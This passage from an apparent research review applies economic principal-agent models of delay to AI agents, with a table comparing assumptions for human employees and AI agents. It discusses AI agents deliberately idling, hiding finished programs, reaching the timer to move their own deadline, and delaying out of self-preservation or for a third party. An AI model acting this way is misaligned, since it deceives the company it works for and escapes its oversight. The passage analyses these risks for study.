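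The models of delay support the complaint that small details can change the results. The risk of cancellation makes the agent work harder in Chen and Ishida's model but less hard in Bozzoli and Pommey's, because the models differ in when the agent receives its reward. The complaint about unforeseen actions is less serious for delay, because a company can easily foresee that an agent might idle or hide a finished program. That complaint becomes more serious if the agent finds a way to change its own deadline.

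Researchers writing in 2026 are more confident. Rauba and colleagues argue that developers should analyse groups of AI agents as principal-agent problems whenever the agents have private information and goals of their own. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen recommend treating an AI agent as a rational player, arguing that better models will fit that description more closely. Sreenivas and Larson expect AI agents to delegate to one another more often, which would make the principal as fast as the agent it supervises.

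These papers take up the research that Carlier and Davidson called for. The evidence that agents have private information is strong, but the evidence that they have independent goals is weaker. Rauba and colleagues rely heavily on tests that threatened models with replacement or gave them conflicting goals, and Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for self-preservation only "weakly plausible". Tomašev and colleagues expect this to change once agents act for different people and companies with unknown objectives. An agent could then delay to benefit whoever sent it, even if it had no preference of its own about continuing to run.

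### Assumptions and consequences

| Assumption in the models | Human employee | AI agent | Effect on the prediction of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort is a burden | Work is tiring | Someone else usually pays for the computation | Removes delay that only saves effort; leaves delay caused by *b* |
| The principal can pay for speed | Bonuses work | Promises in the prompt may have no effect | Strengthens it if the agent has a benefit from continuing |
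| Limited liability | Partly true | True of the agent, not of the provider | Strengthens it, unless the provider sets the pace and pays for delay |
| Nothing follows the task | Often false, because other jobs exist | True if the run ends at completion | Strengthens it; another task for the same instance removes the gain |
| Reputation restrains delay | Often true | True only if the agent has a lasting record that affects it | Strengthens it for an instance without memory |
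| Patience is fixed | Largely true | Developers influence it in training | Either direction |
| One party gains from delay | True | Instance, model and provider may differ | Depends on which one controls the pace |
| Replacing the agent is costly | Usually true | A new instance can take over saved work | Weakens it, unless the agent values its successor's gains |
| Only the agent sees completion | Often true | Automatic tests can detect it | Removes concealed completion if the company can test all the work |
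| The principal cannot observe effort | Often true | Records exist, but may be too long to read | Weakens it for small tasks, less so for large ones |
| The agent cannot move the deadline | Usually true | Depends on its access to the company's systems | Strengthens it if the agent can reach the timer |
| Preferences are fixed | Largely true | Training can change them | Weakens it if neutrality training works, except for benefits unrelated to run length |
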